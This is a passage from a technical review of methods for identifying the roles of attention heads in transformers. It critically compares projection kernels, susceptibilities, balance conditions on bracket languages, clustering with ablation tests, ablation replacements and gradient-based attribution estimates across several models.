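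Elhage and colleagues found high composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the test on a model of this kind and found that only one of two previous-token heads had a high score with the strongest induction head. They argue that a few directions with large weights can dominate the score and hide the rest of the overlap. A common preprocessing step that simplifies the weights also changed the scores substantially.

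Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights. Each head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its queries, keys and values each depend on a 64-dimensional subspace too. Let B be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace that the earlier head writes to, and B′ the same for a subspace that the later head reads. The projection kernel is

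PK = ‖BᵀB′‖² = Σ cos² θ(i)

The angles θ(i) measure how closely the two subspaces line up, starting with their best-aligned pair of directions. PK is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. For two random subspaces of this size, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3. In the two-layer model, PK was high for both connections to the strongest induction head and low for every other pair.

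In GPT-2 small, some of the highest PK values match connections that path patching had found. PK is high for the connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and of two backup name movers. It is also high for connections from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

To measure the match more broadly, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads and checked how well the ranking picked out heads with a known role in the indirect-object task. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over query, key and value connections. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25 in GPT-2 small because 36 of its 144 heads counted as known.

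| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

The projection kernel did better than the composition score in all three models, but a score of 0.395 is still far from that of a reliable detector. In GPT-2 small, the composition score hardly beat chance. For value connections in that model, two general measures of matrix similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428, higher than both the composition score and the projection kernel (0.289).

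The test is also weaker evidence about circuits than it may seem. It checks whether the heads in high-ranking pairs are known heads, not whether the known heads are connected in the way the ranking implies. Yamagiwa and colleagues also arrived at 36 known heads by adding to the 26 that Wang and colleagues tested by intervention. The added heads ranked among the top ten on a previous-token or induction score, so the test partly compares one structural summary with another.

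The projection kernel (PK) misses some of the original circuit's connections. The 20 value connections with the highest PK include none of the circuit's connections from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values. The weaker connections to the S-inhibition heads' keys aren't even in the top 30. A circuit built from the strongest overlaps would therefore lack its middle part.

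PK can also single out heads that nobody has shown to matter. Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small overlaps strongly with so many earlier and later heads that it looks like a hub. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it mostly attends to its own position, so it could read what earlier heads wrote there and pass it on. But they acknowledge that the residual stream already carries that information forward. The next step would be to ablate the head to test whether it matters.

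A score based on weights alone can't show which connections a head uses on a particular prompt, because the weights are the same on every prompt. Franco and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names, but the overlaps between 9.9 and the earlier heads are identical for both orders. Weight-based scores are also limited in many recent models because groups of heads share their keys and values, which gives those heads tied scores.

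### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each head by its susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the material is a trained model, and the influence is a small shift in its data, for example towards computer code or legal text. The response is the expected change in φ(h), the rise in the model's overall loss when only the weights of head h move away from their trained values.

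Measuring this doesn't require retraining the model on the shifted data. The researchers sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, with a preference for those that keep the loss low, and compute a covariance. For a shift towards a single token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ(h; x, y) = −Cov[φ(h), ℓ(x, y) − L]

Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that token and L is the loss on all the data. Each head therefore gets a signed score for every token, and averaging these scores gives the head's score for a whole dataset.

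The sign is meaningful once the head's average has been subtracted. A negative value means that changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make the continuation y less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the head supports y. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses y.

They applied the method to a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They computed scores for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and ran principal component analysis on the scores. In layer 1, the first component accounted for 99.14% of the variance and was nearly the same for every head. It mostly reflected whether a token begins or ends a word.

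The second pattern accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in layer 1, but it separated the known groups of heads. It set the induction heads (1.6 and 1.7) and the three layer-0 heads that feed them apart from all the other heads, including the six multigram heads in layer 1, which help predict common short sequences of tokens. The split appeared in all four training runs examined. A third, weaker pattern included three heads that earlier work had linked to closing brackets, though it matched that group less neatly.

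The intervention evidence comes mainly from earlier ablation work on the same model, by some of the same researchers, which supplied the labels for the heads. The match with those labels is impressive because the susceptibility calculation doesn't use them. But without the labels, someone would have had to guess which pattern to look at, since the relevant one accounts for 0.39% of the variance. A shared pattern also doesn't show which head feeds into which.

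Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with zero-ablation for two heads on two datasets. For individual tokens, the correlation between a head's susceptibility and the change in loss after its removal was negligible. They see this as an advantage of the method, because it means that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But for these heads, a token's susceptibility would also not predict how much the model's prediction depends on the head. The two results can both be correct, because susceptibilities are based on random changes to a head's weights, while zero-ablation removes its output completely.

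### Bracket languages and the balance condition

These comparisons test whether a structural summary of a trained model matches what is already known about that model. Wen and colleagues instead ask what structure a model needs to solve a task. They chose a task simple enough to answer that question mathematically.

The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth of a bracket is the number of brackets still open after it. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the type of the last unmatched open bracket. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each open bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to use this method, because they attended to the last unmatched open bracket.

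Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Write s(q, x) for the match between the query at bracket q and the key at bracket x in the second layer, before the softmax. The balance condition is that, for every matching pair,

s(q, open) − s(q, close) is the same for all closing brackets q

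The ratio of attention on an open bracket to attention on its partner must therefore be the same, whichever closing bracket the attention comes from. The condition does not require the model to attend most to the last unmatched bracket.

The proof that a perfect model must meet this condition resembles a standard argument about formal languages:

1. Take a sequence that ends in a closing bracket and insert the same matching pair into it many times. The correct prediction doesn't change.
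2. Each inserted pair adds a fixed vector to the output of the attention layer, apart from a common scale. If this vector isn't zero, the total grows with every pair.
3. Normalisation rescales the total to a fixed length. With enough pairs, their contribution swamps everything else, including the type of the last unmatched bracket.
4. A model that is right at every length must therefore make the two brackets in a pair cancel. This fixes the ratio of attention between them, because the lengths of their value vectors, which determine that ratio, don't depend on q.

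The argument relies on every bracket contributing something after normalisation. Wen and colleagues also prove the converse for suitable first-layer vectors, that if the balance condition holds, some choice of the remaining weights makes the model optimal.

Uniform attention, in which a head attends equally to every earlier token, satisfies the condition trivially because all the differences are zero, but it can still solve the task. In the sequence "([]", the value vectors of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving the vector of "(" at depth 1. In a longer sequence, one vector remains for each open bracket and encodes that bracket's depth. The MLP can select the deepest one and predict the matching closing bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck sequences of any length, and the models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached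 over 99% accuracy.

A uniform pattern contains no information about brackets, so a score based on attention to the right bracket would make this second-layer head look unimportant. Yet without the head's output, the MLP would receive only the type and depth of the current bracket, which is not enough to choose the next closing one. The cancellation happens in the values, so looking at attention alone would not reveal it.

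A second theorem covers nearly optimal models. In these models, a matching pair's contribution can be nonzero, but relative to the rest of the signal it must shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sequence length. But the theorem requires an extremely low loss. With the two bracket types and even odds used in the experiments, the permitted loss falls by a factor of 16 for each extra token. Ordinary training is unlikely to reach such a low loss, so the exact bounds probably don't apply to the trained models.

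### Two models with the same weight matrix

Wen and colleagues also prove that inspecting a single weight matrix may reveal nothing about what the model computes. They consider a target transformer of L layers and a wider transformer of 4L layers with random weights. With high probability, one can make the larger model closely approximate the target only by setting some of its weights to zero, without changing the others.

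The construction uses 2L layers to imitate the target, while the other 2L, which can be at any depth, pass their input through almost unchanged. Given any one weight matrix in the large model and two target transformers that behave differently, we can prune the large model to approximate either target while leaving exactly the same entries in that matrix. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell the two pruned models apart.

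The theorem is about which models can exist. It rules out a guarantee that works for every transformer, but it doesn't estimate how often inspecting a matrix would mislead in practice, because gradient descent doesn't normally produce a pruned random network with half its layers idle.

### Accurate models without the expected pattern

Training might still favour the stack-like pattern even though other solutions exist. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on sequences like those in training, but most did not attend in the stack-like way.

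The patterns also varied between models that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers measured the difference between two patterns by summing the squared differences between their entries, and averaged the result over 40 starting points.

| Model | Average difference between patterns |
|---|---|
| Standard two-layer model, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard two-layer model, without position encoding | 2.27 |
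| First layer restricted to bracket type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random patterns | 2.85 |

The patterns of equally accurate standard models thus differed almost as much as random patterns do. The third row is a partial exception. With a fixed and very simple first layer, different starting points led to similar patterns, but changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded type and depth still produced different ones.

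The balance condition was more informative than the attention pattern. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, models that violated it more tended to be less accurate. The researchers then penalised models during training when putting matched brackets in front of a sequence changed their predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. A quantity computed from the model's internals can therefore predict its behaviour, but this one combines queries, keys and values, and it came from an analysis of the whole task.

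Wen and colleagues aim their results at methods that inspect one part of a model in isolation, which they call myopic. They say their findings do not contradict work on circuits, which studies how the parts fit together, and they don't claim that readable attention patterns never occur. Their experiments used only one head per layer, so there were no heads to rank within a layer. The results therefore bear on what a head's form reveals about its job, not on how to choose between heads.

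### Clusters of heads tested by ablation

Another approach is to look for groups of heads that become active together. In the preprint *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tests whether such groups matter to how the model works. The test, which Xu calls closure, removes a whole group and compares the damage with that from removing random sets of the same number of heads.

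For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token, and noted whether it was above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each pair of heads tended to be above or below their medians together, after accounting for all the other heads. Xu grouped the heads by the strength of these links, and used both co-activation and labels based on where the heads attend to choose the number of clusters and which one to test.

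The study covers two ordinary 1B-scale models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on natural text and on synthetic text with repeated sequences. It also covers OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. A rise in loss means the ablation made predictions worse.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random sets | Change in the correct token's logit |
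|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the cluster | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, all other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Xu counts all four tests on Pythia and OLMo as passes, though the synthetic test on Pythia is a weak one. The clearest pass is OLMo on natural text, where removing ten heads in the first two layers cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random sets of heads never raised the loss.

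A pass shows that a set of heads matters more than the random sets did, which is a weaker claim than that the set is a circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense. Xu didn't test faithfulness by running the clusters on their own, search for missing heads, or trace connections. In the synthetic test on OLMo, removing the five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer. Xu takes this as a sign that the cluster is minimal, but it doesn't show that each of the five is necessary.

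### Weak points in the ablation tests

Each test used only five random sets, so a cluster no different from a random set would still have the largest effect of the six about one time in six. Xu reports most results as the number of standard deviations from the controls' average, and five values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. For OLMo on natural text, the loss is 36 standard deviations from that average, largely because the five controls happened to be very similar, as Xu points out. The rise in loss was smaller than in the synthetic test.

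In the natural-text tests, the controls may also have come from different layers than the clusters. Xu drew controls from the same layers as the cluster in the synthetic tests, but describes no such restriction for natural text. The two natural-text clusters in Pythia and OLMo lie in the earliest layers. Perhaps ablating any ten heads there would do more damage than ablating ten heads from across the model.

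The synthetic test on OLMo has a more basic problem, which is that the model could barely do the task. Before any ablation, it predicted the right token on only 20 of 2,000 texts (1%), and removing the cluster reduced this to 5 texts. Its loss was 9.47, not far below the 10.8 that a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would give. The test therefore provides little evidence about which heads carry out the task.

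Pythia's result on natural text shows why the choice of measure matters. The correct token's logit fell by 3, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes this to later layers partly making up for the missing heads, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main indicator. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The loss is minus the log-probability of the correct token, so on average that log-probability hardly moved. The simplest explanation is that the competing tokens' logits fell too. Accuracy did drop from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads had some effect on the predictions, and a logit difference would have given a clearer idea of its size.

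### The cluster whose removal improved the loss

OLMoE is the preprint's main counterexample. Clusters of heads computed over all the natural texts barely matched the labels based on attention. Xu then divided the texts into four groups according to which experts the model used. In one group of 637 texts, the clusters matched the labels with a score of 0.191, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten random divisions of the same texts gave an average best score of 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the structure was unlikely to be an accident of dividing the texts.

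Even so, removing the most isolated cluster in that group lowered the loss, and lowered it more on texts outside the group. Xu concludes that the heads were mostly adding noise. In this case, statistical evidence that heads act together didn't show that the model benefits from them.

The failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. Within the group, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52. Such a fall counts as damage by the preprint's own criteria, but Xu describes it as an effect in the wrong direction. The loss improved at the same time, so the competing logits must have fallen further. Xu also used only zero-ablation.

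Heads can be part of a circuit even if removing them improves the loss. In GPT-2 small, removing the negative name mover head 10.7 raised the logit difference, but the head is part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. A test that includes heads only if removing them hurts performance would leave it out.

### Attention patterns and effects during training

Xu also applied the ablation test to earlier checkpoints of the models. Each test used the heads that had a particular attention pattern at the end of training, such as attending to the first or previous token. Xu measured how strongly these heads already showed the pattern, as a multiple of their attention to other positions. The threshold for labeling a head was 30.

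After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token scored only 0.6, which indicates no preference for it. Removing them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing the random control sets did, although the effect on the loss was within the normal range for the controls. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already had a strong pattern, with a score of 74, but removing them improved the loss relative to the controls and did not reduce accuracy.

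Xu interprets the OLMo result as function appearing before form. The ablation shows that the heads mattered at that stage, but they may have been doing a different job from the one they do later, when they attend to the first token. A previous-token head contributes to induction only if a later head uses what it writes, so the Pythia result could simply mean that no such later head had developed yet. Xu leaves the cause open, and the ablations don't test for it.

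In OLMoE, the score for the first-token attention pattern rose about sixfold, from 29.6 to 187, between 419 and 838 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the drop in accuracy from removing the heads with this pattern, measured against the controls, hardly changed, going from 6.1 to 5.8 standard deviations. The model already depended on these heads at the earliest checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so someone tracking only the attention pattern would have dated the important change too late.

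## Evidence from changing one head at a time

Attention patterns and weights can suggest which heads to study, but testing whether the output depends on a head requires an intervention. In a single-head ablation, the researcher runs the model twice on the same prompt and changes one head's output in the second run. The weights and the outputs of earlier components and other heads in the same layer are the same in both runs, so any difference in the model's output must come from the change to that head. The result is therefore causal evidence, unlike a DLA score or an attention pattern.

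The result is still one number per head. It measures the total effect of the head's output through all later components, but not which of them it affected or what information they received. Two models can have identical ablation effects for every head and still have different connections between their components, as the theory section showed with heads P and Q.

### The case for ablation

Kadem and Zheng, whose review traces the history of head interventions, argue that ablation gives the most faithful explanation available for individual heads. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions, which is different from circuit faithfulness. They apply two tests, which they credit to Jacovi and Goldberg: removing the components identified as important should do substantial damage, and removing those identified as unimportant should do little. Attention weights can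 fail both tests, but they say ablation passes because it measures the damage directly.

This argument is sound but close to circular. An ablation score predicts the effect of removing a head because it measures that effect on certain prompts with a certain replacement. It may not predict the effect of a different replacement, or of removing the same head along with others. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that the two tests assume removing a component has the same effect whether or not other components are present, and that this assumption often fails. They also point out that a head may do several unrelated jobs, and that ablating it removes all of them at once.

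Some details in the review need checking against the original studies. For example, it describes head 9.9 in GPT-2 as a suppression head that works against the indirect object. Wang and colleagues identified 9.9 as a name mover and found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct name.

### Deletion and spoofing

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something else, even if that is zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that this can harm the model in two ways. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information that the head carried about the prompt, and only this harm reflects what the head contributed. The second, spoofing, happens when the replacement misleads later components. It may make the prompt look like a different prompt, or it may create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

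Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, assigns 100% probability to the correct label for each, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input removes the same information, but the classifier then assigns 100% probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

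For an attention head, it helps to split the write into two parts:

a(x) = μ + v(x)

Here μ is the head's average write over a set of reference prompts, and v(x) is the part that varies with the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why ablation methods disagree. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only v(x).

| Replacement | What later components receive | What the measured effect includes |
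|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the head | Loss of both μ and v(x) |
| Mean | μ | Loss of v(x), plus any harm from an average that never occurs on a real prompt |
| Resampled | The head's write on another random prompt | Loss of v(x), plus misleading information from the other prompt |
| Counterfactual | The head's write on a matched prompt without the relevant information | Loss of whatever differs between the two prompts |
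| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Loss of v(x), with as little spoofing as a constant allows |

Li and Janson proposed the last method. They choose the constant

a* = argmin E[loss(model with the head's output set to a, intact model)]

where the minimum is over all constants a and the average E is over prompts for the task. In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

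No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage than a*. For a constant such as zero or the mean, this follows from the definition of a*. A resampled write is random, so its expected damage is an average of the damage from many fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. None of these replacements contains information about the current prompt, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

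### Five replacements on one task

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using indirect-object prompts. They measured damage as the KL divergence between the ablated and intact models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random distinct ones.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
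|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

Replacing the median component's output with the best constant did only about a ninth of the damage that replacing it with zero did. Most of a typical zero-ablation effect in this experiment therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. The order of the components also changed. Of the methods compared, zero-ablation had the lowest correlation with counterfactual ablation, so these two methods could easily lead researchers to study different heads.

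Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable benchmark here because the two prompts share nearly all their tokens, which limits spoofing. It isn't a ground truth, though, and it leaves in place everything the two prompts have in common, such as sentence structure. The percentages cover heads and MLPs together, so the figures for heads alone may differ.

A head can be useful to the model and still have a small effect under optimal ablation. If it writes the same signal on every prompt in the task, for instance that a name should come next, a constant can supply that signal instead. The head then scores near zero under both mean and optimal ablation, although the model would do worse without its output. Zero-ablation would detect this dependence, but the score would also include the effect of any spoofing the zero causes.

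"Mean ablation" can refer to different procedures. Li and Janson averaged a head's output over prompts, separately at each token position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) averaged over both prompts and positions, which also removes any information about position. This single-author preprint is by a different Wang from the lead author of the indirect-object study.

### When the replacement decides the result

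An informal experiment posted on a forum shows how much the results can differ. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find its source, the author ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences containing a repeated token.

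Head 12.3 seemed to drive the feature because zero-ablating it reduced the feature's activation by 57%. But mean-ablating it raised the activation by 7%. No head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation, and a draft that presented head 12.3 and the feature as a circuit was abandoned.

The head may still matter despite the second result, because the average came from the same set of sequences. All of them contain a repetition, so the average may have preserved part of the signal that the feature responds to. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and the author did not try resampling. At most, the second result shows that the 57% drop depended on using zero as the replacement. When the author ablated head 12.6, another feature fell by about 30% under both methods, so some links between heads and features persist when the replacement changes.

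Replacing a head's output with zeros or with a mean sometimes makes little difference to the result. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had found most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of the problems. On a general measure, performance fell by only 1.0% with either method. The five heads were tested as a group, so the result doesn't establish that the two methods agree on each head.

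*Thinking Sparks!* kept zero-ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often did little to distinguish one group of heads from another. The paper interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely, since zero-ablation can't establish more than that.

### A hook in the wrong place

Code can also make the replacement in the wrong place. If it zeroes a slice of the attention module's final output, it removes part of every head's contribution, because the output matrix has already mixed the heads (as described in the theory section).

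In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims*, a preprint by Juli Huang, the scores from this faulty version were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones. The two scores for a head differed by an average of 0.067 nats (the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). Correctly ablating a random head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.029 nats.

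Huang found the faulty code in an existing implementation, so other published rankings may contain the same mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's own code includes a check on a small model that confirms the intervention zeroes the chosen head's output before the mixing and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

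Huang tested GPT-2 small on copying and on arithmetic. A copying prompt gives four words, then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. In an arithmetic prompt, the model should add two numbers from 1 to 20. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts.

Accuracy on arithmetic was already zero, so no ablation could lower it. On copying, an ablation could lower the right word's probability considerably without changing accuracy, as long as that word stayed the most likely. Huang therefore ranked the heads by the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. Ablating the top five heads one at a time lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats. That reduces the right word's probability by about a third, and many correct predictions could stay correct even then.

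The log-probability of one answer falls if any competing token's logit rises, so it can't distinguish confusion between the four words from a general loss of confidence. A logit difference between the right word and one of the other three would measure more directly whether the model can still identify which word to copy.

### Matched controls and task specificity

A head can reach the top of a noisy ranking partly by luck. To guard against this, Huang chose the top five heads on one half of 200 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

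Huang then compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. The random sets had an average effect of 0.029 nats and the same-layer sets 0.051, against 0.412 for the top five. No control set matched the top five (p = 0.001 for both comparisons), which rules out luck in the selection. But when a ranking is this stable, its top five heads are almost certain to have a larger effect than five others, so these controls provide little evidence about what the heads do.

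In a harder test, which measured task specificity, Huang subtracted each set of heads' average effect on arithmetic from its average effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the top five heads, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). A larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome, gave a difference of only 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

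The original difference implies that ablating these heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. Much of the damage may therefore have been general disruption. But the model couldn't do arithmetic even before the ablation, so a fall in log-probability there doesn't mean that a working computation broke. A task that the model performs well would have been a more informative control.

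In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, ablating the top five heads reduced the log-probability on copying by 0.586 nats, of which 0.492 was specific to copying (p = 0.001). Single-head ablation can therefore sometimes find task-specific heads, despite the result for GPT-2 small.

### A top five without the induction heads

Induction heads are known for the copying task, so we would expect some of them to be in Huang's top five. Wang identified the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small by how much they attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

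| How the researcher chose the heads | Heads |
|---|---|
| Largest effect of zero-ablation on copying (Huang) | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 |
| Strongest induction attention on repeated random tokens (Wang) | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |

The lists have no head in common. Mean-ablating all five induction heads together removed 60.8% of the model's advantage from repetition. For five control sets from the same layers, the median loss was 0.5% and the largest was 1.4%.

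Several things could explain the mismatch. If the induction heads do similar work, or backup heads take over, ablating any one induction head would do little damage. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where a change reaches almost every later component, and zeroing them also removed their average output. Some of these early heads may still help with copying. Head 0.10 is one of the duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, which attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. The prompts also differed, with Wang using long blocks of random tokens and Huang using four common English words. Repeating Huang's experiment with mean ablation would help separate these explanations.

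*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) provides some support for the first explanation. Zero-ablating only the strongest induction head reduced copying by 9.6 standard deviations more than the average of 24 random heads in OPT-125M, and by 4.3 in Pythia-160M. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant. The importance of a single induction head varies between models, although all the models tested had heads with very strong induction attention.

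In the same experiments, ablating the MLP in the head's layer had a comparable or larger effect. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP lowered the copying score by 2.16, while ablating the head lowered it by 1.41, so a head can have a clear effect without being the main component.

### Gradient estimates

Ablating every head separately is expensive in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Let M be the measured output, such as a logit difference, and let Δa be the change that an intervention would make to a head's output. Attribution patching estimates the effect as

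effect ≈ ∇M · Δa

where the gradient ∇M describes how M responds to very small changes in the head's output. The estimate is exact if M changes along a straight line as the head moves from its old output to the new one.

Suppose instead that M = a² and the intervention reduces a from 1 to 0. The slope at the starting point is 2 and the change is −1, so the estimate is −2, but M really falls by 1. Adding the second-order term corrects this:

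effect ≈ ∇M · Δa + ½ Δaᵀ H Δa

H contains the second derivatives of M, which describe how the slope changes. In the example, H is 2, the extra term is +1, and the corrected estimate is exactly −1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient-based estimates with actual patching on single connections between components. The agreement was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) described two ways a gradient can miss an important component. One is saturated attention, which Elhage and colleagues had already noticed in an induction head. The other occurs when a component's large positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero.

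Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how later components respond to the change. They measured this error on the five components with the largest true effects for each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their correction adds the second-order term, in one step or in five smaller ones.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
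|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the change was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, most of the error remained even after five steps. Model size alone doesn't predict the error, since the plain estimate for Gemma-2-2B was off by 7.4% on a different task, comparing two-digit numbers.

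Such errors can change which heads a researcher keeps. In GPT-2, head 4.11 ranked 7th by activation patching on the indirect-object task but 27th by the gradient estimate, which made its effect 4.4 times too small. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classified it as a previous-token head.)

Zhang and Wang also suggest comparing the size of the second-order term with that of the estimate, and patching or correcting a head when the ratio is high. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were fine.

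On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the corrected ranking recovered all of the 20 heads with the largest effects when patched one at a time, and the plain estimate recovered 95% of them. The estimate can therefore replace single-head patching, but it also misses whatever single-head patching misses, including the connections between heads.

### Ranking heads by their weight gradients

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, a single-author preprint, tested a different kind of gradient score. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had 16 heads and four MLPs. The score for a component is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, averaged over 50 batches and adjusted for the number of weights:

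G = average of ‖∇W loss‖ / √(number of weights)

For heads, W covers the value and output matrices. The score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. Unlike attribution patching, its formula includes no replacement and no direction of change, and it doesn't estimate the effect of removing the component's output. A head can be essential even if small changes to its weights barely affect the loss.

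Ye ranked the heads by G and by how much accuracy fell when each head was ablated alone, then compared the two rankings. The correlations between the rankings are averages over nine models for reversal and ten for sorting.

| Task | Rank correlation, mean ablation | Rank correlation, zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The choice of replacement made little difference here. On sorting, the correlation with mean ablation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across models that differed only in their random initialization. Each model has only 20 components, so individual correlations are noisy, but the drop in correlation from reversal to sorting is clear.

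Ye calls components "hidden heroes" if they rank much higher by ablation than by gradient, and "gradient bloats" if the reverse. On the sorting task, the heroes were mostly in the last layer and the bloats mostly in the second. The average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last. The gradient score therefore partly reflects a head's depth, and comparing components within each layer might have produced a better match with ablation.

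The abstract calls the bloats' impact negligible and the heroes essential, citing a 36.4-percentage-point fall in accuracy when Ye removed the heroes. That figure comes from reversal, the task on which the gradient score did well. On sorting, where the correlation collapsed, removing the top two heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points. Removing the top two bloats together lowered it by 25.4 points, even though the gradient had ranked these heads too high by single-head standards. The sorting results varied widely between models.

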